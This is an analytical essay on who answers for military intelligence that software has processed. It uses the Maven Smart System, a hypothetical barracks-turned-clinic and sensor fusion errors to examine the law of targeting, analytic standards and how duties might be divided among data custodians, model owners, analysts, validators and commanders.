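# Human responsibility for military intelligence processed by machines

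## Machine-processed intelligence and what it means to answer for it

Military intelligence is information about an adversary or an area that commanders use to decide what to do. For most of its history, an analyst studied the photograph or an operator watched the radar scope, and each wrote down what they took it to show. Software now does much of that initial examination. Programs find vehicles in drone video, match a radar return to a satellite image and draw the result on a map, often before any person has seen the underlying data. Machine-processed intelligence is information that software has detected, classified, merged or summarised before a person judges it.

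Armed forces that use such software generally insist that people still make the decisions, and in a narrow sense this is usually true, since a person approves the strike or moves the battalion. But somebody also has to judge whether the picture on the screen is good enough to act on. It is much less clear who makes that judgment, or whether they have what they need to make it.

The software in question is a decision-support system, which analyses information or recommends actions but leaves the decision to a person. An autonomous weapon, once switched on, selects and attacks targets without further human action. In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) argue that the long international debate about autonomous weapons has overshadowed other military uses of AI that might matter more. Decision-support systems are not new. One example is a program that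 calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, and a navigator can check the result on paper. Newer systems rely on machine learning, in which a program extracts statistical patterns from large datasets. How such a program gets from input to output is often hard to follow, which makes it opaque to the people who use it.

### The Maven Smart System

American drones in the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan recorded more video than analysts could watch, and nobody reviewed some of it, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Project Maven began in April 2017 as an attempt to have machine learning do the first review of such video. Google supplied technology until 2018, when it withdrew after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over as the main industrial partner.

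Software first used to label drone imagery became a command platform largely through exercises. In a series called Scarlet Dragon, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which deploys at short notice to crises abroad, worked with developers in 90-day cycles of building, testing and revision. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) draws on interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors to describe the resulting software, which highlights images for analysts to review, passes candidate targets to the officers who choose among them, and sends the chosen targets to firing units.

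The name "Maven" now refers to two things. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which produces intelligence from maps and imagery, took on the imagery part of Maven in January 2023, according to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. Its computer-vision models are called NGA Maven. The Maven Smart System is the platform where users see those models' detections alongside other information.

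Satellite imagery, drone video, ground radar, intercepted signals, documents and the positions of friendly forces go into one map. The reporter Katrina Manson, who has written a history of the project, found that the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly. Large language models, which are programs trained on broad collections of text, now let users ask questions about this material in ordinary English.

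User figures come from officials and do not all measure the same thing. In May 2024 the Pentagon signed a contract to extend the platform to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). In Breaking Defense's *AI 'unchained'* (2025), NGA's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, gave a figure of 20,000 active users, but that figure was for NGA Maven. The newest number comes from James Mazol, the Pentagon's deputy undersecretary for research and engineering, who put the platform's users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and at over 100,000 that September, and linked the increase to the war with Iran (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Mazol did not specify whether "using" means holding an account or working in the system every day.

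The platform has also become more established. In March 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that it become a program of record, a formally approved purchase with its own place in the budget, by the end of September. His letter was disclosed in *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Newsmax. In October the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands, including reserves, according to Terrill's *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (2026). Poland has since bought it for its entire armed forces, under the codename Saturn, according to TechRadar's *Palantir signs another major government defense deal*. The system is now used for logistics, readiness and budgeting as well as targeting, so many of the people reading its output are not intelligence specialists.

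### From the sensor to the commander

Suppose a drone films a truck beside a warehouse at the edge of a town. A computer-vision model, a program trained on labelled pictures, processes the video and marks the part of the image that resembles a vehicle. On a Maven screen, that part appears inside a yellow box. Analysts used to do this step, called detection, by watching the footage, but now they start from the boxes. Footage without a box may get no human attention at all, so a truck that the model misses can go unnoticed, leaving people at later stages with no sign that it existed.

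The model then classifies the object, for example as a "missile launcher", perhaps with a score of 80%. The score can be read as a probability only if the model is well calibrated, so that about 80 of every 100 objects with that score are launchers. An analyst used to make this judgment, and a colleague could ask her how she had made it. Analysts working in Maven still review and confirm the labels. CSIS describes the process as quick and straightforward, which helps when there are thousands of labels but also raises the question of how closely analysts examine each one.

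NGA now labels products that no person has touched "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). Whitworth explained in Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* that the label also shows whether a machine analysed the image or only sent out the result. He wanted commanders, the secretary of defense and the president to know this so they could ask further questions, and he added that targeting, warning and safe navigation may still need a human double check. This is unusually direct official evidence that finished intelligence can reach a senior reader before any person has examined it.

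The truck detection then goes into fusion, which combines reports from several sensors or sources into one estimate. Software compares the detection with, for instance, a radar contact and an intercepted radio call, and attaches all of them to a track, the system's running record of one object's position, movement and supposed identity. *Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations* (Preece and Cerutti, 2019) describes such systems as a stack of layers in which each layer's inferences become the input to the layer above. A wrong classification can therefore enter fusion looking like any other piece of data, and combining it with other reports can make the error even harder to see.

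People used to do this joining by hand. In a presentation quoted by CSIS, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, recalled "eight or nine systems, where humans were literally moving detections left and right." The work was tedious, and Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Project Maven day to day, estimated that staff spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. But whoever copied a detection from one terminal to another had at least read it, and might have noticed that the radio call came from the wrong side of the river.

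The truck now appears on the display as a symbol in the situation picture, the merged view of tracks, identities and context that staff and commanders rely on. An intelligence officer would once have prepared that picture and briefed it, including any doubts. Maven's founders wanted a more direct route. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, an interview with Hendrix (2026), Manson described much of Cukor's fight as an effort "to go around intelligence and deliver AI straight to operations." Sending information directly to the people who act on it can remove the person whose job was to question it.

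Finally, the commander may read a summary instead of the map. At US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, staff built a tool inside Maven that summarises the previous 24 hours in about 15 seconds. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* (2026) reports a claim by an official there that the same work used to occupy four or five people for hours, but found no independent check of it. If the official is right, the commander could once question four or five people who had each read some of the underlying reports.

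People did not look carefully at everything in the past either. A technology chief at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's imagery. Realistically, much of what sensors collect would go unexamined if a machine didn't process it first. A person may still be present at every point along the truck's route, but the process now works without one, so a person is there only if somebody decided to put them there.

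### Accurate and still inadequate

In the warehouse example, analysts correctly recorded the building as an army barracks five years ago. The soldiers left two years ago, and the building is now a clinic. When a satellite passes over today, a model detects a building with the right outline at the right coordinates, fusion software matches it to the old record, and the display shows a barracks.

The detection is accurate, since the same building is still there, and a test of the model on this image would score it as a success. But the intelligence is useless for a decision to bomb the building. It lacks adequacy, which means being accurate, current, complete and well sourced enough for the particular decision it is to support. A helicopter pilot who needs to know where the tall buildings are can safely use the same record despite the change of use, because the building is an obstacle whatever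 it is used for. Similarly, a position that is wrong by 300 metres is no use for aiming a shell but is good enough for deciding where to send a drone for a second look.

This is why better models are not enough. NGA lists among Maven's achievements an improvement in accuracy "to meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance". Even if that is true, the clinic is still on the map as a barracks, because the label is out of date and detecting buildings more accurately will not correct it. Provenance would help, meaning a record of where a piece of information came from, when someone collected it and what has been done to it since. A person still has to read the date and judge whether the information is recent enough for what they are about to do.

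### Power without knowledge

Being responsible for a judgement here means having a duty to answer for it, by giving one's reasons when asked and accepting blame if they were poor. Philosophers usually attach two conditions to this, control and knowledge, which both go back to Aristotle's discussion of voluntary action. The control condition requires that the person had power over the outcome, so nobody blames a sentry whom the enemy has tied up. The knowledge condition requires that the person had access to what they needed in order to judge. Ignorance excuses only those who could not reasonably have found out, so an officer who never opened the file is still answerable for what was in it.

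Machine processing can leave people in full control of a decision but without the knowledge behind it. The commander who has to approve the strike on the "barracks" can refuse, and the strike can't go ahead without her. But if her screen shows a symbol and a name, with no date or source, she can't tell this target from one that analysts checked this morning. Palantir says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets. That statement is about control, and it can be completely true of this commander while she is still in no position to answer for the judgement.

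Commanders have traditionally trusted analysts rather than inspecting the raw data themselves, and analysts' minds are opaque too. A standard of responsibility therefore cannot require the commander to understand everything personally. But the analyst had looked at the photograph, could explain why it showed a barracks, and could be blamed for carelessness. The commander knew little directly and relied on a chain of people who each knew their part. If software replaces several of those people, the chain can end in a record that no one has examined. Probasco notes that Maven can also restrict data and change the display according to a user's role and clearance. This is useful for sharing with allies, but it means the approving officer may see less than the analyst did.

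CSIS is more optimistic, arguing that Maven can speed up targeting without sacrificing analytical rigour or the quality of judgement. Its evidence covers speed and staff numbers, which don't show whether the people approving targets judged well. Nadibaidze and colleagues see a risk that, in certain situations, humans will stay formally in charge without enough involvement or critical thought.

Someone chose what the commander's screen would leave out. If she could not have known how old the record was, the question is whether the people who designed the display, or those who accepted it for this use, are responsible.

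### What can stand in for full knowledge

No commander can follow every step from the sensor, so she needs a substitute for the steps she does not see. One candidate is explainability, the degree to which a system can give a person usable reasons for a particular output. An analyst who asks why a truck is labelled "launcher" might get the image back with the long tube and stabilising legs highlighted, and can then judge whether the system has mistaken drainpipes for launcher parts. Preece and Cerutti argue that such assurance matters particularly when decision-makers have no technical training and are unfamiliar with the sensors. The reasons have to be usable by that person in the time available, so a complete printout of the model's internal numbers would be useless.

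Most of the time, though, users get abstraction, meaning that the display presents a simplified result and leaves out the system's internal workings. A fighter pilot sees one symbol for an approaching aircraft, with its height and heading, but not the radar returns or calculations behind it. This helps because a pilot who had to read radar returns would have no attention left for flying. Abstraction does harm when it removes something the decision depends on, as it did with the date on the barracks.

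A person can also rely on a system without any insight into how it works, as people rely on a compass, provided the trust is warranted. Trust is warranted when it matches how reliable the system is in the current conditions and rests on evidence of that reliability. Probasco recounts how soldiers using Maven noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather shifted, and went back to the developers to improve it. They could notice this without knowing how the algorithm worked, but they had to have watched it in both kinds of weather. A unit that had seen it only in clear weather would have had no grounds for trusting it in fog.

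Such evidence also becomes outdated when the software changes. Anthropic's Claude model supplied Maven's language functions when the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk in 2026. CSIS reports that the label required vendors to remove Claude from products for Pentagon work, although Anthropic challenged it in court. What a headquarters had learned about the reliability of one model's summaries would not apply to its replacement, even if the screen looked the same.

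Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine more than the evidence warrants, either by accepting its output without enough checking or by missing what it fails to flag. For example, an analyst near the end of a shift may have forty of a model's yellow boxes to confirm. The first thirty-nine were right. She glances at the fortieth for half a second and confirms it, although it labels a farmer's water tanker a "fuel truck". She also doesn't notice the launcher under netting at the edge of the frame, where the model drew no box. The system's log will correctly record that a human analyst reviewed the image.

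## Deciding who judges the intelligence and by what standard

The analyst who confirmed the water tanker as a fuel truck was reviewing the model's detections, as her unit had asked. Quite possibly nobody had told her whether the label had to be good enough for an air strike or only good enough to keep on the map. Suppose she believed it was only for the map, while an officer later in the process assumed she had checked it for a strike. Two people have then approved the intelligence, but neither has judged whether it is good enough for a strike. Commanders can prevent this only before the system goes into use, by naming who judges each part of the intelligence picture and what standard they apply. The law sets a minimum standard for attacks. Intelligence services have more detailed standards, but they wrote them for reports by human analysts.

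### The duty to verify a target

The main legal rule is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. People who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective, and not a civilian, a civilian object or something with special protection, such as a hospital. They must also choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, and they may not attack if the expected harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. The United States never ratified the protocol, but *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* (Quéguiner, 2006) treats the duty to verify as a codification of law that already existed.

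According to Quéguiner, then a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, the duty does not require any state to own advanced reconnaissance equipment, but attackers must systematically use the most effective means reasonably available to them. In his account, a commander may attack only when all the information at her disposal has convinced her that the target is military. If she is in doubt, she must get more information first, and bombing on mere suspicion breaks the law. But an attacker who took every feasible precaution and still made a mistake has not acted unlawfully.

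One of Quéguiner's cases shows how good data can still fail this test. In Iraq in 2003, American forces attacked buildings where they believed senior Iraqi leaders were, relying partly on satellite phone traces. A trace located a phone, but the legal question was who was holding it. Voice matching and informants could have established this if they had been reliable, but Quéguiner concludes that they apparently were not. Machine-processed intelligence often has the same problem. For example, a model that recognises a building's outline provides evidence of its shape, when the legal question is how the building is used.

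Under Articles 50 and 52 of the protocol, attackers must, in case of doubt, presume that a person is a civilian and that an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a house or a school, is not in military use. US military guidance now contains a presumption of civilian status too, according to Devitt (2022), a researcher on military ethics at the University of Queensland. Devitt points out that this presumption makes forces more dependent on their data sources and on whatever automation analyses them.

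A presumption that applies in cases of doubt works only if somebody doubts. The commander who sees the clinic marked as a barracks, with no date, has no reason to doubt it. Whoever decides what reaches her screen therefore also decides, in effect, when the presumption applies.

If time passes between the planning and the attack, the attacker also has to update the information. Under Article 57, an attack must stop if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive. This rule applies to people well below the commander. Quéguiner's example is a tank driver with orders to fire on a bridge who sees fleeing civilians sheltering under it. He can't assume that the planners thought of them, and must at least suspend his fire and ask. In April 1999, NATO told reporters about a pilot who had already released his weapon at a radar site when he noticed a church beside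 it, and who steered the weapon into the woods. An arrangement that lets only the commander halt a strike would be hard to reconcile with this rule.

The duty isn't limited to attacks. The first paragraph of Article 57 requires "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations, including troop movements. Some readers treat this paragraph as a preamble, but Quéguiner argues that it has legal force of its own. If so, an officer who uses the situation picture to route armoured vehicles through a town is also responsible for judging whether the picture is good enough.

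Whether a person must do the verifying is disputed. Some lawyers read Article 57 as prescribing an analysis that has to be completed, and think that software might one day complete it as well as people do. The more common position is that people may rely on automated tools for parts of the evaluation, but humans remain responsible for the legal conclusion. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) reports this position from years of talks between states. How much people may rely on the tools is still in dispute. Even on the first reading, somebody has to decide that the software is fit to do the analysis, so the difference matters less for assigning work than it might seem.

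### What is feasible when software sets the pace

The standard depends mostly on the word "feasible", which governments have argued about since the protocol's signing. The British delegation first declared that it meant whatever was practically possible in all the circumstances at the time, including those relevant to military success. That seemed to let an army put its own convenience first. When Britain ratified the protocol, it added humanitarian considerations to the declaration.

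Software can raise the standard, because a check becomes feasible once a force can make it quickly and reliably. Suppose a headquarters has a platform that can show the date of every record and compare last week's satellite image with last year's. Twenty years ago its planners could have said that finding the old image would take three days. If it now takes a minute, they can no longer give that reason for skipping the check. This doesn't oblige them to run every tool they own. A check by a model that nobody has tested on the kind of building in question adds very little, and one that takes two hours is no use when a launcher is about to fire.

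Software can also reduce the time available to examine each target. Suppose a headquarters has two officers who validate targets, each working a twelve-hour shift and needing half an hour per target. Together they can examine 48 a day. If new software proposes 200, they can leave 152 unexamined or give each one about seven minutes. It would be odd to judge what was feasible by those seven minutes, when the headquarters had chosen the software, the staffing and the daily output goal.

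Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues directly that a force that shortens its own time for verification cannot use the lack of time as an excuse. This is an advocacy group's reading, and Article 57 does not mention self-imposed pressure. A commander could also reply that speed has a real military purpose, because a missile launcher left alone for another half hour may kill people on her own side. I think the two positions can be reconciled by asking where the pressure comes from. No staff officer can remove the urgency created by a launcher that is raising its missile, but a queue of 200 mostly fixed buildings creates no such urgency.

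Quéguiner accepts faster procedures, with criteria fixed in advance, for targets that appear suddenly, provided the procedures leave room for practical precautions. In Iraq in 2003, collateral damage assessments reportedly worked rather well for planned targets and much worse for those that appeared suddenly.

A force might also defend itself by citing its overall record. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the war crimes prosecutor found that a small number of failures does not necessarily make precautions inadequate in general. Quéguiner agrees up to a point, but adds that each incident still needs its own review and that repeated failures oblige a force to change its precautions. A model's 95% accuracy is likewise an average over many cases, so it is little help in judging whether anyone should have checked the date on the clinic.

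### What command responsibility adds

The legal doctrine of command responsibility is narrower than the everyday use of the term, which often means that the commander answers for everything. Under Article 86 of the protocol, superiors are responsible for violations by their subordinates if they knew, or had information from which they should have known, and failed to take feasible steps to prevent or punish them. Devitt quotes the legal scholar Miller, who infers that commanders must understand the purpose, capabilities and limits of the weapons they use, and must keep enough control to meet their duty under Article 86.

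The doctrine is hard to apply to software because a model is not a subordinate and can't commit a crime. An analyst who confirms a wrong label in good faith probably hasn't committed one either, so there may be no violation for the commander to have prevented. She still has her own duty to verify. The doctrine is more useful for its attention to warning signs. If three units have reported that the building database is out of date and she keeps approving strikes from it, she can no longer plead that she didn't know.

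### Standards written for human analysts

The law requires a commander to be convinced but sets no standard for judging intelligence. In the United States, that standard is set by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually known as ICD 203, obliges analysts to be objective, independent of politics and timely, to use all available sources, and to follow nine rules of "tradecraft". ODNI reapproved the standards in June 2023, according to its *IC Analytic Standards*.

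Several of the nine rules are directly relevant to machine reports. Analysts must describe the quality of their sources, including the age of the information and the possibility of deception. They must separate information from assumptions and judgements, consider alternative explanations, and explain when a judgement has changed. They must also express likelihood in fixed terms, such as "likely" for 55–80% and "very likely" for 80–95%.

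ICD 203 distinguishes the likelihood of an event from confidence in the evidence and reasoning behind the estimate. An analyst might judge an attack likely but have low confidence in that judgement because it depends on one informant. ODNI forbids putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence because readers mix them up.

A companion directive, ICD 206 (ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*), requires almost every version of a covered report to carry sourcing information, such as citations, descriptions of individual sources and a summary of the source base. A newer supplement sets out how officers should cite AI-generated reports and services, including classification models, according to MeriTalk's *ODNI Unveils New Open Source Data AI Services Guidelines*.

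NATO's traditional grading system is shorter and suits a busy headquarters better. A letter grades the source's reliability, from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), or F if nobody can judge it. A number grades how likely the information is to be true, from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable), or 6 if nobody can judge it. The grades are separate because a source's reliability does not determine whether a particular report is true. A report graded B2 comes from a usually reliable source and is probably true.

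### One machine report against these standards

The report on the truck beside the warehouse reads "missile launcher, 80%", with a position and a time. An analyst has to grade the report before passing it on.

Whoever grades the report first has to decide what the source is. The drone's camera may deserve an A, but the grade for the model that interpreted the video should depend on its record with similar vehicles, weather and camera angles. If nobody has tested the model in such conditions, its grade should be F. A single grade for the whole report will tend to reflect the camera's reliability, because the camera is the part people know. The unit could avoid this by grading the camera and the model separately.

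The number is even harder to assign. A 1 means "confirmed by other sources", and the report seems to qualify because the system matched the truck to a radar contact. But if the system was searching for a contact near a suspected launcher when it made the match, the radar contact is weaker confirmation than it seems.

The 80% figure falls exactly on the border between "likely" and "very likely", which is a minor problem. A bigger one is that many systems call this number a "confidence score", although under ICD 203 it would be closer to a likelihood. It does not show how good the evidence is. A model can give a high score to a blurred picture of a vehicle that was never in its training data.

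Even a well-tested score can mean different things in different places. A model might flag 90% of launchers and wrongly flag 5% of other long vehicles. On a test set with equal numbers of each, about 95% of its flags would be correct. In a district with 10 launchers among 1,000 long vehicles, it would flag nine of the launchers and about 50 of the other 990 vehicles, so only about 15% of its flags would be correct. In ICD 203's terms, a flagged vehicle would go from "very likely" to "very unlikely" to be a launcher, though the model is the same. Someone who knows the district has to correct for how rare launchers are there.

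The report also mixes information with judgement. It presents "missile launcher", which is a conclusion, in the same form as the coordinates. It leaves out the alternatives too. The model may have given some weight to "crane lorry", which a human analyst following ICD 203 would have had to mention.

These standards may not apply. ICD 203 covers the analytic products of intelligence agencies, and a yellow box that goes straight to an operations room, as Maven's founders wanted, may never become such a product. A commander who wants the standards to apply to what her staff see on the map would be wise to order it explicitly.

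Following the standards may not make judgements more accurate. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* identifies three assumptions behind ICD 203: that people can apply the standards consistently, that the standards capture the main elements of good reasoning, and that good reasoning leads to more accurate judgements. Language models make it more important to question the last two, because they can write a summary with the approved likelihood terms and a neat source statement whether or not good reasoning lies behind it.

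### Rules and talks in 2026

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, calls for appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that it therefore omits the software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets and ranks courses of action. They think this software shapes the options before any person sees them, and that policymakers have neglected it because they presume it preserves human judgement.

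They want the directive to require a specific accountable individual for each engagement in which AI generates targets or recommends lethal force. They would also require operators to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage, and lawyers to review the software as a "means or method of warfare". The first proposal would end the confusion over who approved what. But it would mainly determine whom to blame if the named person did not know the date of the barracks record, because naming her gives her no new information.

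Congress has concentrated on the models. Section 1533 of the defence act for fiscal 2026 provides for a Pentagon team to develop a standard framework for assessing them. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want more money for testing in the meantime. ODNI's *ICD 505* puts each intelligence agency's chief AI officer in charge of overseeing that agency's AI work. These measures should make it easier to tell whether a model performs well, but they leave open who decides whether an output is good enough for a particular strike.

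Britain's Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, its policy on dependable AI across defence, in November 2024. It covers decision-support software even if that software doesn't count as a weapon. It also makes senior officers in the different parts of defence responsible for AI there. That is closer to what a headquarters needs, although an officer at that level can't judge individual reports.

Legal reviews are another way to make these decisions. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review new weapons, means and methods of warfare. Assaad and Dorsey (2025) argue in *Designing Lawful Military AI* that a change of use like Project Maven's, from analysing video to targeting, should trigger a fresh review. Such a change should also trigger a review of who is assigned which duties, since the people who accepted Maven for analysing video had not judged it for choosing targets.

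The oldest international talks, held under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, deal only with lethal autonomous weapons (Dorsey, 2025, *Proportionality under Pressure*). The UN General Assembly has begun a broader discussion of military AI, and its resolution 80/58 led to informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026. Before these exchanges, Human Rights Watch called for an immediate moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until states have put safeguards in place. Informal exchanges can't bind anyone, and a treaty would need its own negotiation. Blanchard and Bruun set out three options for states: add decision support to the talks on autonomous weapons, start a separate process, or do nothing specific. They think the choice will depend on political appetite.

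### The commander, everyone or no one

Military lawyers usually begin with the commander's responsibility. Assaad and Dorsey write that commanders remain responsible for verifying and validating targets whatever technology they use, and that nobody can hand this duty to a machine. The argument for this is practical as well as legal. The commander can refuse the strike, demand more evidence or stop using the system, and always holding her responsible gives her a strong reason to do so.

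The main objection comes from the knowledge condition. Devitt writes that a person who was misinformed by others is not blameworthy unless she prevented herself from being properly informed. Devitt fears that operators will become "moral crumple zones", absorbing the blame for a failed system as the front of a car absorbs a crash, while the people who built and maintained the system escape blame. A commander could end up taking the blame in the same way.

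In *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, Villar distinguishes control, the power to approve or reject, from judgement, which involves examining the circumstances of the particular target. She argues that software that generates ready-made target profiles deprives people of the context they need, so their approval means little. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, see a similar danger in reports of Israeli practice since October 2023, arguing that such systems have become involved in identifying, selecting and nominating targets. Villar's conclusion seems too general, because human staff also hand commanders ready-made target lists. Judgement depends on whether the person approving a target can go back to the image, the dates and the doubts behind it, which some systems will allow and others won't.

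Defenders of the commander's responsibility can answer that her ignorance is partly her own doing. Even if she does not know that a particular record is old, she can know that her display never shows dates. If she accepts the display anyway, she is answerable for that choice. This reply is good where she had a choice, but much weaker for a junior commander who received the system from headquarters last week.

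The alternative is to share responsibility along the chain. Quéguiner wrote in 2006 that each link has its own level of liability, with intelligence services answering for unreliable information and commanders for incompetence, negligence or bad faith in using it. Data owners and developers are also links, and Koch has proposed placing part of the responsibility in the design of the system. Devitt also discusses the political scientist Neta Crawford's argument that much civilian harm comes from an organisation's rules, training and procedures, and that the organisation itself should bear moral responsibility for it.

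Critics call the weakness of shared responsibility the "many hands problem", because each contributor can blame the others. A developer can say that she never knew how the army would use the model, and the data owner can say that nobody told him a strike depended on his record. The usual reply is to make each person responsible for a defined task. The data owner, for example, then answers for the record's date, whatever the developer did.

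Some philosophers doubt that this is enough. Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that there may be no one it would be fair to hold responsible for what an autonomous weapon does, since neither the programmer nor the commander could have predicted it and punishing the machine makes no sense. Others call this a responsibility gap. Blanchard and Bruun see related problems in decision support, although it looks like an easier case because a person still decides whether to attack. When an opaque output is used early in the targeting process, it can be hard to reconstruct why anyone decided to use force, and many people will have contributed to the decision.

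Part of this dispute comes from using "responsibility" to mean several things. Devitt takes from the Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI a distinction between five kinds: causal, moral, legal, role and virtue. Role responsibility is a duty to deal with something, and a commander can assign it in advance, so it need not leave a gap. Moral blame depends on what the person could know and do. Criminal guilt requires even more, and a dozen small lapses may kill people in a clinic without any one of them amounting to a crime. The state can still be responsible under international law if its precautions were negligent. The gap is therefore real for criminal punishment and sometimes for moral blame. Assigning duties well can shrink the gap in blame, but only if people are given the evidence and the power to stop along with the duty.

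### Dividing the work for one target

For the clinic that the map still shows as a barracks, a headquarters might have the data custodian keep the database of buildings and the model owner answer for the detection model's performance. The target validator would check proposed targets against the law and the rules of the operation before they reach the commander.

| Role | What they must judge | Evidence they need | Power to stop |
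|---|---|---|---|
| Data custodian | Whether the entry "barracks" is recent enough to support a strike | Date and origin of the last human confirmation; reports of a change of use | Mark the entry as expired, which blocks its use for targeting |
| Model owner | Whether the model works for this sensor, region and type of building | Tests in similar conditions; error reports from units; history of software changes | Suspend the model for a region or a purpose |
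| Analyst | Whether the building is in military use now | The new image, the old entry with its date, other recent reports, signs of civilian use | Refuse to confirm, or change the label to "use unknown" |
| Target validator | Whether the intelligence is adequate for an attack, as opposed to navigation or surveillance | The analyst's reasons, the age of each source, lists of protected sites, legal advice | Return the target or remove it from the list |
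| Commander | Whether to attack, given the remaining doubt and the expected civilian harm | The validator's account of what staff know, how old it is and what is missing | Refuse or postpone the strike, order another look, stop using the system |

In this case the custodian has the best chance of catching the error, because the entry is five years old and nobody has confirmed it since. The model owner could do her job perfectly and still not catch it, because the model only recognises outlines. She should at least state in writing that a detection is not evidence of how people use a building. If the analyst then sees an ambulance at the door, she can change the label even though the software's match is correct.

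Most of this work falls in the second of the six phases of the military targeting cycle that Dorsey describes, when staff develop and prioritise targets. But the strike comes in the fifth phase, perhaps weeks later. Someone, most obviously the validator, therefore needs the duty of checking again shortly before the strike, and this second check is easily forgotten on a list of 200 targets.

The powers in the last column can leave a commander short of intelligence. A cautious custodian could let half the database expire, and the commander would soon want him to stop. She may be right to overrule him, for instance when she needs the buildings only as landmarks. The system should then record her name and her reason, because she is now responsible for the judgement. Small headquarters will also be tempted to let one officer act as both analyst and validator on the night shift, which leaves that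 officer checking their own work.

The model owner may be the hardest person to appoint. She may work for a contractor, outside the chain of command, and the company may treat its test results as confidential. A commander can't order her to hand them over or to suspend the model at short notice. Unless the contract provides for both, a service member has to hold that role, with enough access to the system to switch the model off.

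## How sensor reports are combined and what the combination hides

The data custodian and the model owner each answer for one input to the situation picture. Serious errors can arise even when both have done their jobs well, because software then has to combine the inputs. This step, called fusion, is useful because two imprecise measurements of the same truck, properly combined, locate it better than either one does alone. But the validator who judges the result sees one symbol in place of several reports, and she can't tell from it whether the reports agreed or whether they were really separate.

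Koch warns in *On Ethically Aligned Information Fusion for Defence and Security Systems* that fusion software almost always reports some objects that don't exist or misses some that do. Following the truck beside the warehouse through the process again, more slowly, helps show where such errors come from.

### Measurement and detection

A radar measures how long an echo takes to return and which direction it comes from. Software converts this into a map position, using the radar's own location and the angle of its antenna. If the recorded angle is wrong by one degree, a truck 50 kilometres away appears almost 900 metres from its true position. In the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) point out that heat, wear and software updates can all shift a sensor's settings over time. The map position no longer shows which angle the software assumed,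 and taking more readings doesn't correct the error. Averaging a hundred readings cuts the random error to a tenth but leaves the 900-metre error unchanged, so the stated precision improves even though the map still shows the truck in the wrong place.

Late reports cause similar trouble. If a truck is driving at 15 metres per second and a report about it arrives 40 seconds late, software that uses the arrival time will place the truck 600 metres behind its real position. Gammelli and colleagues recommend keeping a short history, inserting the late report at the time of measurement and recalculating everything since. If the report is older than the stored history, the software can include it with extra uncertainty or drop it, and staff may never learn that it was dropped.

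Detection software passes on signals above a set threshold and drops the rest, because otherwise the map would fill with false detections from rocks and birds. But a truck under netting might leave a faint trace on radar and another in infrared, each just below its threshold. A system that combined the raw signals might find the truck, but one that combines only finished detections can't, because the software has already discarded both traces. The truck's location then appears empty on the map, just like an area that no sensor has covered.

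### Association and movement

When a detection arrives, software must determine whether it belongs to an existing track or to a new object. It typically predicts where each tracked object should be by now, then compares the distance between that position and the detection with the uncertainty in both. If the fit is good enough, the software uses the detection to update the track. A simple system keeps only the best match, so if a detection fits one truck slightly better than another, the system keeps no record that the match was uncertain.

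Suppose a missile launcher and a farm lorry meet at a junction under trees. The tracking software has already labelled one of them "launcher" because of an intercepted radio call. When the two vehicles come out, the software swaps them, and the label follows the lorry. Every position on the screen is still accurate to a few metres, and confidence in the label is as high as before because nothing has contradicted it. An analyst could suspect the mistake only if she knew that the tracks had come close together and that the radio call came before they did.

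The software can also assign detections of two vehicles to one track. It may then place a single vehicle somewhere between them, perhaps in an empty farmyard. The commander doesn't know that a second vehicle exists, and if it is civilian, her estimate of civilian harm leaves it out. The opposite error is to create two tracks for one vehicle, which can make three launchers look like six.

Many systems estimate movement with a Kalman filter, which alternates between prediction and correction. It predicts a truck's position from its last known speed, then moves that prediction towards the new measurement, giving more weight to whichever has the smaller stated error. The system can then discard the measurement and keep only the running estimate. If the truck goes behind a hill, the filter can keep predicting without corrections. The calculated uncertainty grows, but the truck's symbol on the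 display may continue smoothly down the road after the truck has stopped outside a school.

### Identification and old records

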